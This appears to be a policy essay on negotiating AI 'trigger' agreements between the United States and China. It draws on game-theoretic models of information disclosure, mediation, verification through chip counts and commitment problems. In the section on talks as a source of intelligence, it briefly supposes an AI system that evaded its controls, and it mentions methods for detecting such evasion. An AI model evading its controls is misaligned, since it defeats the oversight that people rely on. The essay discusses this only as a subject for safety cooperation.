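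Evaluators working inside a company, unlike outside testers, can compare the model they have been given with the one that employees use, which makes it harder for the company to look weak by submitting an old model. They can also interview researchers and check their answers against computing logs. IFP wants CAISI to place some of its staff in American AI companies for similar reasons. Inside access would narrow the range of possible answers, but METR's experience suggests that the range would still be wide.

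A foreign government would get much less from the arrangement. An evaluator at Anthropic can't rule out a secret project at another company or in a government laboratory. Beijing would also have to trust American evaluators whose best evidence it couldn't see. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral third party could in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state had complied. In practice, each side may suspect the third party of bias or of working for the other side's spies. Saddam had good reason for this suspicion because the CIA used UN inspections in Iraq for spying.

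### Whether AI has an equivalent of naval tonnage

Critics of AI treaties doubt there is anything suitable to measure. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before a summit between Trump and Xi, argues that the United States and China should talk but sign nothing. It says "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". Counting a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, reveals little about what the model can do, and research that complies with a treaty looks the same as research that violates it.

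R Street Institute supports this with two cases. Japan withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built warships without regard to its limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. According to R Street Institute, both agreements failed because compliance was hard to verify and breaking them brought few consequences.

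The naval case doesn't fit that diagnosis. Coe and Vaynman find that the powers could agree on the treaty's limits on large warships because those limits were unusually easy to verify. Shipyards needed years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Spies might have missed a small excess in tonnage, but it would have made little difference. The treaty restrained the building of large warships for over a decade and ended when Japan openly left. Better inspections would not have changed Japan's mind, so the case illustrates the risk of broken promises.

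The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better precedent for the sceptics. Biological research, like AI research, has many legitimate uses and can take place in ordinary buildings. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so the case shows what can happen when states don't try to verify an agreement, but not whether verification could have worked.

Negotiators can count chips instead of parameters, which is the most direct reply to R Street Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty on this basis. Frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the supply chain for making them is concentrated. The treaty would require governments to locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. It would ban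 training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It is much stricter than most trigger agreements would be, because it aims to stop development before AI can automate its own research.

Chips are a worse measure than tonnage because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at the limit they propose will become more capable over time. They would therefore restrict some research on algorithms too, and enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much harder than counting chips.

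A small counting error may also matter more for AI chips than it did for battleships, because it could hide many forbidden training runs. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month. By the median estimate, smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Breaking a higher limit takes more chips, so a treaty aimed only at the largest projects could tolerate a less accurate count.

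R Street Institute is therefore mostly right about triggers defined by the share of research that AI systems do, since nobody can count that from outside. It is less convincing about AI agreements in general. Negotiators could define the trigger by something countable, such as the computing power a laboratory devotes to research, and accept that it only roughly tracks automation. Or they could keep automation as the milestone, measure it from company records at known sites, and use chip counts to limit how much research could be happening elsewhere. The second design would be closer to what the parties care about, but it would need inspectors inside the laboratories, and each government would have to decide how many of its secrets to let them see.

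## Deciding how much each side should learn about the other

Accurate information about the leader can help a follower make an offer the leader will accept. But it can also make the race more dangerous if the talks fail, because how much risk states take depends on how close they think their rival is.

### How disclosure affects safety in the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has a research capability between 0 and μ, with every level equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus s. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

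If the winner's technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is "enmity", or how much a state minds losing. A disaster leaves both states with 0, so at η = 1 a state finds losing as bad as a disaster.

The state with the better performance doesn't always win. Its chance is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in performance and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the better state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. In a decisive race, a small sacrifice of safety can therefore change who wins.

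Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. Capabilities are unknown when neither state knows even its own, private when each state knows only its own, and public when each also knows the other's.

When capabilities are private, strong states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway, and weak states take more risks. When capabilities are public, the gap between the states matters most. In a perfectly decisive race, where the better performer always wins, the leader sets its safety at the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster 90 percent of the time, while a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk. Disclosure therefore makes rivals more cautious if they learn that they are far apart and more reckless if they learn that they are close.

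The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting safety would help it, or whether it is weak enough to need a gamble. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on m. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, private information is more dangerous when m is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. As m approaches zero, the danger disappears in both cases because cutting safety hardly improves a state's chances.

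In a perfectly decisive race, public information is more dangerous only if capabilities vary widely enough. The formulas for that case give these risks of disaster when η is 0.9:

| Range of capabilities | Unknown | Private | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

With private information, most of the danger comes from races in which both states are weak, and these become rare quickly as the range widens. With public information, the danger comes from races in which the states are closely matched, and these become rare more slowly.

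In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. When the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This version probably fits AI better, since a laboratory that is behind can still lose control of its systems.

### Which kind of race AI is

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations of information and distance with historical cases.

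| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public information | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race fits well. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa fits less well. It built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race, but it was far behind the superpowers that opposed its programme. The article also suggests that the American missile build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but those claims were false. An honest count would have calmed the Americans by showing them that they were ahead.

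The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and greatly increased its spending. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

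Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when luck matters a lot, and that secrecy is safer near the end. If automated research lets a small lead grow quickly, the AI race will become more decisive as automation rises. Governments would then do better to exchange information about capability well before either reaches the trigger. But nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, and a government can't easily tell when disclosure has become harmful.

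It is also unclear whether the United States and China are close relative to the length of the race. A seven-month lead in released models might be small if the race will take ten years and very large if it will take one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses a related model, finds that when the laggard isn't very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A China that was clearly behind might therefore be more cautious than one that had just discovered it was level.

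### Why disclosure can still be worth the danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements out of their model, so their ranking applies only if the states are going to race. A negotiator also has to consider how disclosure affects the chance of a deal.

Suppose that a deal would prevent a disaster, and that talks fail 40 percent of the time when capabilities are private. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the risk of disaster in a race is 30 percent, according to the table of disaster risks, so the overall risk is 0.4 × 30 percent, or 12 percent. Disclosure would raise the risk in a race to 38 percent, but it would still make a disaster less likely overall if it reduced the failure rate of the talks below 31 percent. In the two-type example, it would reduce the failure rate to zero.

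Two governments that learn they are close also learn that a race between them would be unusually dangerous. Both then expect to lose more from racing, which widens the bargaining range. But if they race anyway, knowing they are close would make the race more reckless. The worst time to disclose is therefore when the talks are likely to fail for some other reason, such as distrust of each other's promises.

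### Learning more about one's own stakes

A government may also be unsure how much winning is worth to itself. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study what happens when both sides get better at judging this and keep what they learn private. In their model, two sides escalate a confrontation until one gives in or a disaster happens. Both get 0 after a disaster. If one side gives in, it gets 1 and the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it.

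Suppose winning is worth something between 0 and 10 to each side, with every value equally likely. If neither side knows its own value, both act on the average, 5, and the confrontation ends peacefully 29 percent of the time. If each side privately learns its own value, the confrontation ends peacefully 53 percent of the time. If values range from 0 to 1 instead, learning them raises the chance of peace from 80 to 87 percent. A side that learns winning is worth a lot will hold out longer, but a side that learns it is worth little will give in sooner, and either side can end the confrontation by giving in. Both sides also do better on average when each knows its own value.

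Larger stakes make peace less likely. When the average value of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in one of the paper's examples, the chance of peace falls from 87 to 81 percent. Making escalation safer does not change the chance of peace, because both sides respond by escalating further. In this model, an incident hotline that only made each step less dangerous would therefore not make peace more likely, though a hotline could help in other ways.

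For AI, the result suggests that each government should privately study what leadership would be worth after the costs of getting there, without having to show the study to its rival. However, the theorem assumes that the two sides are alike, that both become better informed, and that the value of winning to one is independent of its value to the other. If only one side learns more, a small improvement in its information still helps when the two start out alike, but can make peace less likely when they don't. Much of the value of AI leadership is also common to both countries, since a technology that transforms one economy would probably transform the other. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about information on this common value.

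This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a leader secretly learned its chance of winning and then rejected an offer it would otherwise have accepted. That leader learned something that also determined the follower's fallback, whereas in Sorokin and Winter's model, a side learns only about its own benefit, and nobody makes offers that the other side might misjudge.

### A mediator who reveals only part of what it hears

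Governments that don't want to share information with each other might share it with a third party. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how this can help even if the third party can't enforce anything and knows only what the two sides tell it.

In their model both sides have private information, unlike in the leader and follower example. Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.4 and weak otherwise, and a race destroys a fifth of a stake worth 1. Two equal sides would expect 0.4 each from racing. A strong side racing a weak one would expect 0.6, and the weak side 0.2. An equal split won't always prevent a race, because a strong side that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from racing, more than the 0.5 it would get from the split.

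If the sides tell each other their types directly, the only way to discourage bluffing is for talks to sometimes break down when both claim to be strong. The table compares the best honest arrangement in direct talks with the best a mediator can do.

| The two sides | How often | Direct talks | Mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both weak | 36% | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 48% | 0.6 to the strong side | 0.6 to the strong side three times in four, otherwise an equal split |
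| Both strong | 16% | Race 83% of the time, otherwise an equal split | Race 62.5% of the time, otherwise an equal split |
| Overall risk of a race | | 13.3% | 10% |

The mediator does better because it sometimes proposes an equal split to a strong side without revealing that its rival is weak. A strong side that receives this proposal thinks its rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. It expects 0.5 from racing, so it is just willing to accept. This makes claiming to be strong less rewarding, so a smaller risk of breakdown is enough to deter weak sides from bluffing.

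Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents as many conflicts as an arbitrator who could impose a settlement. This matters for trigger talks because nobody could impose a settlement on Washington and Beijing. Mediation is also common. Third parties mediated 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 percent of those between 1990 and 2001.

The mediator must keep the reports secret and sometimes walk away when both sides claim to be strong, even though an equal split would then suit both. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who can't commit to walking away may do no better than direct talks. Mediation also loses its advantage when the sides hide only their own costs of conflict, since those don't affect the rival's fallback.

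### Why a biased mediator may be believed

Some mediators have their own information, perhaps from their intelligence services. Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a state may then have more reason to believe a mediator who is on its side than an impartial one.

In the two-type example, suppose a mediator has good but imperfect information about the leader and advises the follower. A mediator who cares only about preventing a race will always say the leader is strong, because a follower who believed this would offer 0.7, which both types accept. The follower knows this and ignores the advice. A mediator who wants the follower to do well would advise a low offer whenever the leader was probably weak, so the follower can believe that mediator's claim that the leader is strong.

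Beijing might therefore take a warning about American strength more seriously from a friendly government than from a neutral one. But a friendly government is unlikely to know much about unreleased American models. The countries that know most about them are American allies, which Beijing has the least reason to trust.

### Preparing for the talks by racing

Governments that expect talks may try to strengthen their position first. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds an earlier stage to the mediation model, in which each side can secretly pay to become strong. Before trigger talks, a government could similarly try to automate more research in secret.

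With the numbers from the mediation example, suppose that a side must give up the equivalent of 0.06 of the stake to become strong. If the sides can't talk before making their demands, each becomes strong 40 percent of the time, and they race when both are strong, which is 16 percent of the time. Direct talks make two strong sides less likely to race, so becoming strong is more attractive. If each side now becomes strong 45 percent of the time, the risk of a race rises to 18 percent, and the net effect of direct talks is harmful even though they make each dispute easier to settle.

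A mediator who follows the best strategy reduces the share of sides that become strong to 36 percent and the risk of a race to 11 percent. To keep weak sides honest, the mediator has to make strength as unrewarding as possible. This also weakens the motive to become strong, though the mediator isn't trying to discourage preparation.

Direct talks have this harmful effect only when the cost of becoming strong is in a middle range. In this example, Meirowitz and colleagues prove it for costs between 0.05 and about 0.067 of the stake, a narrow range. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate research regardless of diplomacy. Still, governments that announce talks a year ahead give each other a year to prepare. They could reduce the temptation to build up capability during that year by basing the terms on capability at a date before the announcement, if companies have kept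 usable records.

### Full exchange, a yes-or-no answer, or talks without bargaining

In a full exchange, both governments would open their companies' research records to each other. This would remove most of the opportunity to bluff, but it would also reveal training methods, and two close rivals would learn exactly how close they were.

A third party could instead examine the records and report only whether each country had crossed the trigger, but even this can reveal a lot. Suppose each country's automation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so that the expected gap between the two is 33 percentage points. If the third party announces that both have passed 80 percent, the expected gap falls to about 7 points. The governments would learn that they were close at the point when the race might be most decisive.

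If the duties bind both countries as soon as either one crosses the threshold, the third party need only announce that at least one country has crossed. A country that has crossed already knows this, so it learns nothing about its rival. A country that hasn't crossed learns that its rival is ahead, but the duties would begin for both at the same time. If the duties bind only the country that crosses, the third party would have to name that country, unless it could carry out its duties without the other noticing.

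In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a much more modest US-China dialogue, a regular exchange between technical experts on how to test models and reduce a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Each side would take precautions because it thought them sensible, not in return for concessions, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. Export controls and China's open models would stay off the agenda. Limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

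If nothing depends on what an expert says, the expert has less reason to exaggerate. The two sides could also use the talks to agree early on how to measure automation. But a trigger is a bargain in which each side accepts duties because the other does, so parallel action can't produce one. If both governments expect negotiations to follow, their experts may already be careful about what they admit. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that constrain Chinese development and, more modestly, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now. Their approach seems the better way to begin, provided the governments don't wait for complete trust before discussing a trigger, since automation could pass the milestones useful for a trigger before then.

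### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some supporters of US-China AI dialogue value it for what Washington could learn. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials expect talks to offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She also asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

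Chu is right that experts reveal things in conversation that satellites and published models don't, including which problems worry them and which methods have failed. Even a few hints could help Washington judge whether it is far ahead. The argument may also persuade Americans who distrust China to support talks. But Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to reveal less in those talks.

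Suppose a Chinese expert could describe a failure in which an AI system evaded its controls. If both countries fixed the problem, China would gain 0.03 of the stake. If Washington used the information to attack Chinese systems or to tighten chip controls where they would be most effective, China would lose 0.05 from that. Beijing should let the expert speak if it thinks the chance that Washington would exploit the information is below 60 percent. Every American statement that presents the talks as a way to find weaknesses raises Beijing's estimate of that chance.

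A government that fears exploitation can send people who have little to reveal. At the first US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. China may have chosen its delegation for ordinary bureaucratic reasons, but the choice would also have protected its secrets. Washington will learn more if it asks about subjects on which Beijing benefits from answering candidly even if the United States makes full use of the answer, such as methods for detecting an AI system that evades its controls. Questions about how many chips a Chinese laboratory has, or how automated its research is, would be better left to a third party.

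## Telling a bluffing problem from a promise-keeping problem

When talks stall, a negotiator should ask whether the two governments would reach a deal if a third party they both trusted announced exactly how automated each country's research was. In the two-type example they would, because the follower would know what to offer. In other cases, a government might still refuse to sign because it expected the other to break the agreement in a year. The obstacle would then be a commitment problem, which better information about today's capabilities wouldn't remove.

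*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) calls a dispute purely informational if the states would not fight if they knew everything about each other, and a pure commitment problem if they would fight anyway. Many real disputes combine the two. Powell thought political scientists had focused too much on private information. In their standard models, a state that knows exactly what would satisfy its rival would always rather concede it than fight, however much it is.

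Britain's behaviour in the 1930s doesn't fit those models. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler while they were unsure how much he wanted. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Learning more about Hitler had made Britain more willing to fight. Hitler may have attacked Poland because he doubted that Britain would fight, and Powell accepts that this doubt probably affected when the war began. But Powell points out that Germany attacked Britain in the summer of 1940 because Britain was standing firm, not because Hitler was unsure whether it would.

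### A deal that fails with nothing hidden

Suppose the leader and the follower divide a stake worth 1 in each of six periods, and each knows everything about the other. If the follower races now, while the two are still close, it secures 0.4 of the stake in every period and the leader gets 0.6. Each also takes a one-time loss of 0.1 from racing. If the follower waits, the leader will automate so much of its research during the first period that it can take the whole stake from then on.

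| | Follower's total | Leader's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race now | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Split every period 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Best offer to the follower that the leader would honour | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Both sides would prefer the regular split to racing. But after the first period the leader could take everything, so the follower has no reason to believe a promise of 0.4 in later periods. The most the leader can credibly offer is the whole first period, before its power grows. That gives the follower 1.0, much less than the 2.3 it can get by racing now, so it races.

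Powell's general rule is that a deal fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here racing wastes 0.2, while the leader's fallback rises from 3.5 over six periods to 5 over the remaining five, a shift of 1.5. A smaller shift would allow a deal. To do as well as it would by racing, the follower needs 1.3 from the last five periods, or 0.26 in each. If the leader's advantage stopped growing while the leader would still rather concede 0.26 per period than fight over it, the follower could wait and do no worse than by racing.

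By the same reasoning, an indivisible stake, which Fearon treated as a separate possible cause of war, is also a promise-keeping problem. Powell argues that the two sides could always draw lots. A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning the race could accept a lottery that gave it the whole stake 70 percent of the time, and both sides would avoid the costs of racing. But a leader that lost the draw would break its promise, because it would get nothing by honouring the result and 0.6, after costs, by racing.

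### Why automated research could shift power this fast

Most of the acceleration comes from the last few percentage points of automation, so a leader that went from 90 to 99 percent a few months before its rival could gain more in those months than in all the years before. At 99 percent, one month could produce as much research as eight years did before. Shortages of computing power for experiments might prevent such a gain, but a follower can't count on them.

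Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI systems that help with AI research could produce better systems that help even more, and perhaps better chips as well. They warn that one state might quickly gain a decisive advantage, or that others might fear it would. They also report doubts, since new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, and spies might make any advantage short-lived. The follower's decision depends on whether it believes the leader could gain such an advantage and keep it. Rendall and colleagues expect different parties to reach different conclusions because AI "escapes easy counting".

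Concessions can shift power too. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger, as the Golan Heights did in 1967. Fearon found that the states never fight if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, even when it leads to further demands. They may fight if a concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, would shift the balance sharply. In trigger talks, a few more months of research at 50 percent automation might shift power only slightly, while the same few months at 95 percent might shift it sharply. This is a reason to set the milestone well before automation reaches the level where a few months could make such a large difference.

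A trigger could also prevent the shift in power from happening. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rival by limiting its own future strength, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon armament programmes. In a model where both sides know everything, shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over the sources of their power. Negotiating a trigger agreement is bargaining of this kind. If the agreement kept the leader from automating far enough to take the whole stake, the follower wouldn't need to trust the leader's promise about how to divide it.

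However, the follower would have to know that the leader had stopped. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies states that can choose to build up their power. When rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it, and peace prevails. When the investment can escape detection, a state may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. For a trigger agreement, the question is whether the parties can detect a breakout early enough, and what detection costs.

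### The price of deterring a breakout

Enforcing a promise may be possible but too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war that arises when guarding the status quo costs more than trying to eliminate the threat.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar comparison for an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. In its main example, the pause lasts 36 months and begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because it gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has less to learn as the gap closes.

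Each country can pause or advance in secret. These are the payoffs before anyone pays for monitoring:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan gets these numbers by assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and complete control of the outcome another 4. The countries have equal shares of control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

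If inspectors discover a breakout before the cheater catches up, the other country restarts its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If they discover it too late, the cheater gets 3.2. A country will keep the pause if a breakout has at least a 32 percent chance of discovery in time, since the gamble is then worth no more than 2.5. The time available is the response window. Since inspectors discover breakouts at a steady average rate, the least monitoring that deters one is

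0.383 / response window,

in discoveries per month. The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5, where 2.2 is what a successful breakout gains over racing and 1.5 is what cooperation gains over racing. With a window of 12 months, the countries need a rate of 0.032, which means that inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

That is surprisingly lax, and it works only because the risk of discovery deters cheating. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, a government would need six times as much monitoring to have at least a 90 percent chance of stopping a breakout.

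Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate of discoveries. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the highest rate both will pay for is 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 discoveries per month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months to deter a breakout. Gan calls this the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

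### Why the agreement runs out of time

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in Gan's example computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and closes the gap sooner, so the window shrinks even though neither country has cheated.

| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up, in months | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
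| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race for 1.0 than pay for enough monitoring. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would fund them.

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8. By then the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, and the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start, because the countries would need a window of almost 14 months and have only 12. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.9.

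Close rivals have even less time. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it would need 4.4 months to catch up. At Gan's baseline cost, no agreement with such a follower is possible, but one could begin if the cost were halved.

The parties can extend the agreement by making it more valuable. If it also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. They could also extend it by limiting new chips. The agreement ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, and in the model the window would not shrink if neither country's research capacity grew. A trigger agreement that moved chips to other uses but let the total keep growing would not provide this benefit, because a cheater could move the chips back.

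Gan says the dates are not forecasts. No evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and Gan chose the monitoring cost as an illustration. The leader's chance to cheat also matters, and Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to respond to it. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation may end at month 12.4. Discoveries are always true and public in the model, which counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors learn. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, but in the same example, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would still reach the final capability level first.

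The results also depend heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. In Gan's underlying scenario, a race carries an 80 percent risk, twice the risk used in the payoffs. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. An agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk in a race is only 28 percent, countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately. The most useful result is therefore the direction of change. Monitoring that is good enough at signing may not be good enough a year later, even if published models show the same gap.

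In Gan's model, the countries hide their actions. Each knows exactly how capable the other was when the pause began, but can't see whether the other has since started to advance. In the two-type example, the leader hides its type. A test before signing can reveal a type, but it can't show what a government will do afterwards. The negotiator should therefore spend money on tests if the parties disagree about who is ahead, and on continuous monitoring if they agree on who is ahead but fear a breakout.

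### How each problem makes the other worse

A follower that doubts the leader's promises also has a reason to hide its own strength. Suppose revealing a secret training method would get it better terms, worth 0.05 if the agreement lasts, but would lose it 0.10 if the agreement collapses after the leader has learned to copy or counter the method. The follower should reveal the method only if it thinks the agreement has at least a two-thirds chance of lasting. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* analyses a similar dilemma before a war. A strong state wants its opponent to know it is strong while they bargain, but to think it is weak if they fight, so that it can take the opponent by surprise. Slantchev finds that such a state may pretend to be weak during the bargaining.

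A follower that hides its method for fear of betrayal may look weak to the leader, which will then offer it poor terms that it will reject. To an observer this looks like an ordinary failure caused by private information, but asking the follower to disclose more would not help while it still fears betrayal. Chips in escrow might make it confident enough to reveal the method. So a negotiator may sometimes have to secure the promise before the other side will reveal the facts.

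Disclosure can also expose a commitment problem that uncertainty had kept manageable. In the six-period example, suppose neither side knows whether the leader will gain the power to take everything. If it doesn't, the balance of power stays the same, and the leader can credibly promise the follower up to 2.1 over the last five periods, since racing then would give the leader only 2.9 of the remaining 5. If the follower also gets the whole first period, it can expect a total of up to 3.1 if power doesn't shift and 1.0 if it does. The follower does better by waiting than by racing now as long as the chance of a shift is below 38 percent. At 25 percent, the two sides could sign an agreement. If an inspection then convinced them that the shift was certain, the follower would race while it still could.

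*Peaceful Uncertainty* supports the hopeful half of this example. In its model, states must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than models with perfect foresight predict. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba 2011) supports the other half. Its model combines private information with shifting power, and fighting can continue because the two sides have learned about each other. A state demands more as it becomes surer that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong. If a follower's demands rise after each honest exchange of data, the negotiator should suspect that the data are revealing a commitment problem.

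### Which problem is likely to come first

Oscar Delaney's essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment is the more serious problem. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody could then punish it for breaking a treaty, which is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. A rival that foresees this might attack first, even if it would gladly accept a credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence.

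Delaney's main remedy is therefore to find ways for states to commit themselves, for example by using AI to detect lies. Delaney also favours more transparency, but warns that a country might become more alarmed if it learned more about a rival's AI.

Readers of the essay disputed Delaney's estimate. One had looked into the question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, because undermining a nuclear deterrent is difficult. Another expected advanced AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, so rivals would not feel threatened enough to attack. In the six-period example, the deal would fail if the chance of a shift were Delaney's estimate, but survive if it were the first reader's.

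Delaney writes about war on the eve of superintelligence, but trigger talks would start earlier. The governments would first have to choose a milestone and divide the duties, and at that stage each could gain by misstating how automated its research was. They couldn't tell how serious the commitment problem was without knowing how close each side was to rapid acceleration, which is partly private information. A first agreement could also be short and cover a period of slower automation, so that power would shift less while it lasted. And Chadefaux's result suggests that states may not face a commitment problem at all if they can limit the sources of their power and see each other do it.

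These are reasons to expect bluffing to cause trouble earlier, but they don't show that it matters more. Quek's laboratory experiments comparing the two problems support Delaney's view, as does the possibility that a follower is concealing its strength because it distrusts the leader. Most likely, private information delays agreement on the terms, and the commitment problem then limits how long the agreement lasts and how much automation it can cover.

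### Diagnosing stalled talks

A government can misstate which problem it has. One that is holding out for better terms may say it distrusts its rival's promises, because that sounds more respectable. The rival can test this by offering a guarantee that would address the complaint, such as a larger deposit of chips or a shorter agreement. If the government accepts the guarantee and signs, the complaint was probably sincere. If it raises a new objection, it may have been holding out for better terms. The same approach works for a government that says it needs more data.

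The table shows how these distinctions apply to negotiations over triggers. The two problems can share symptoms, so a negotiator should first try a remedy that takes little effort and see whether the other side's position changes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sides dispute who is ahead, and their positions move closer after a test | Private information about capability | More tests of existing models, or a menu of terms |
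| One side claims great strength but refuses every test, even one that protects its methods | A bluff | A deposit that it loses if it fails a later test |
| Both accept the same figures, but the weaker side wants guarantees | Commitment problem caused by shifting power | Chips in escrow, an earlier milestone, limits on new chips |
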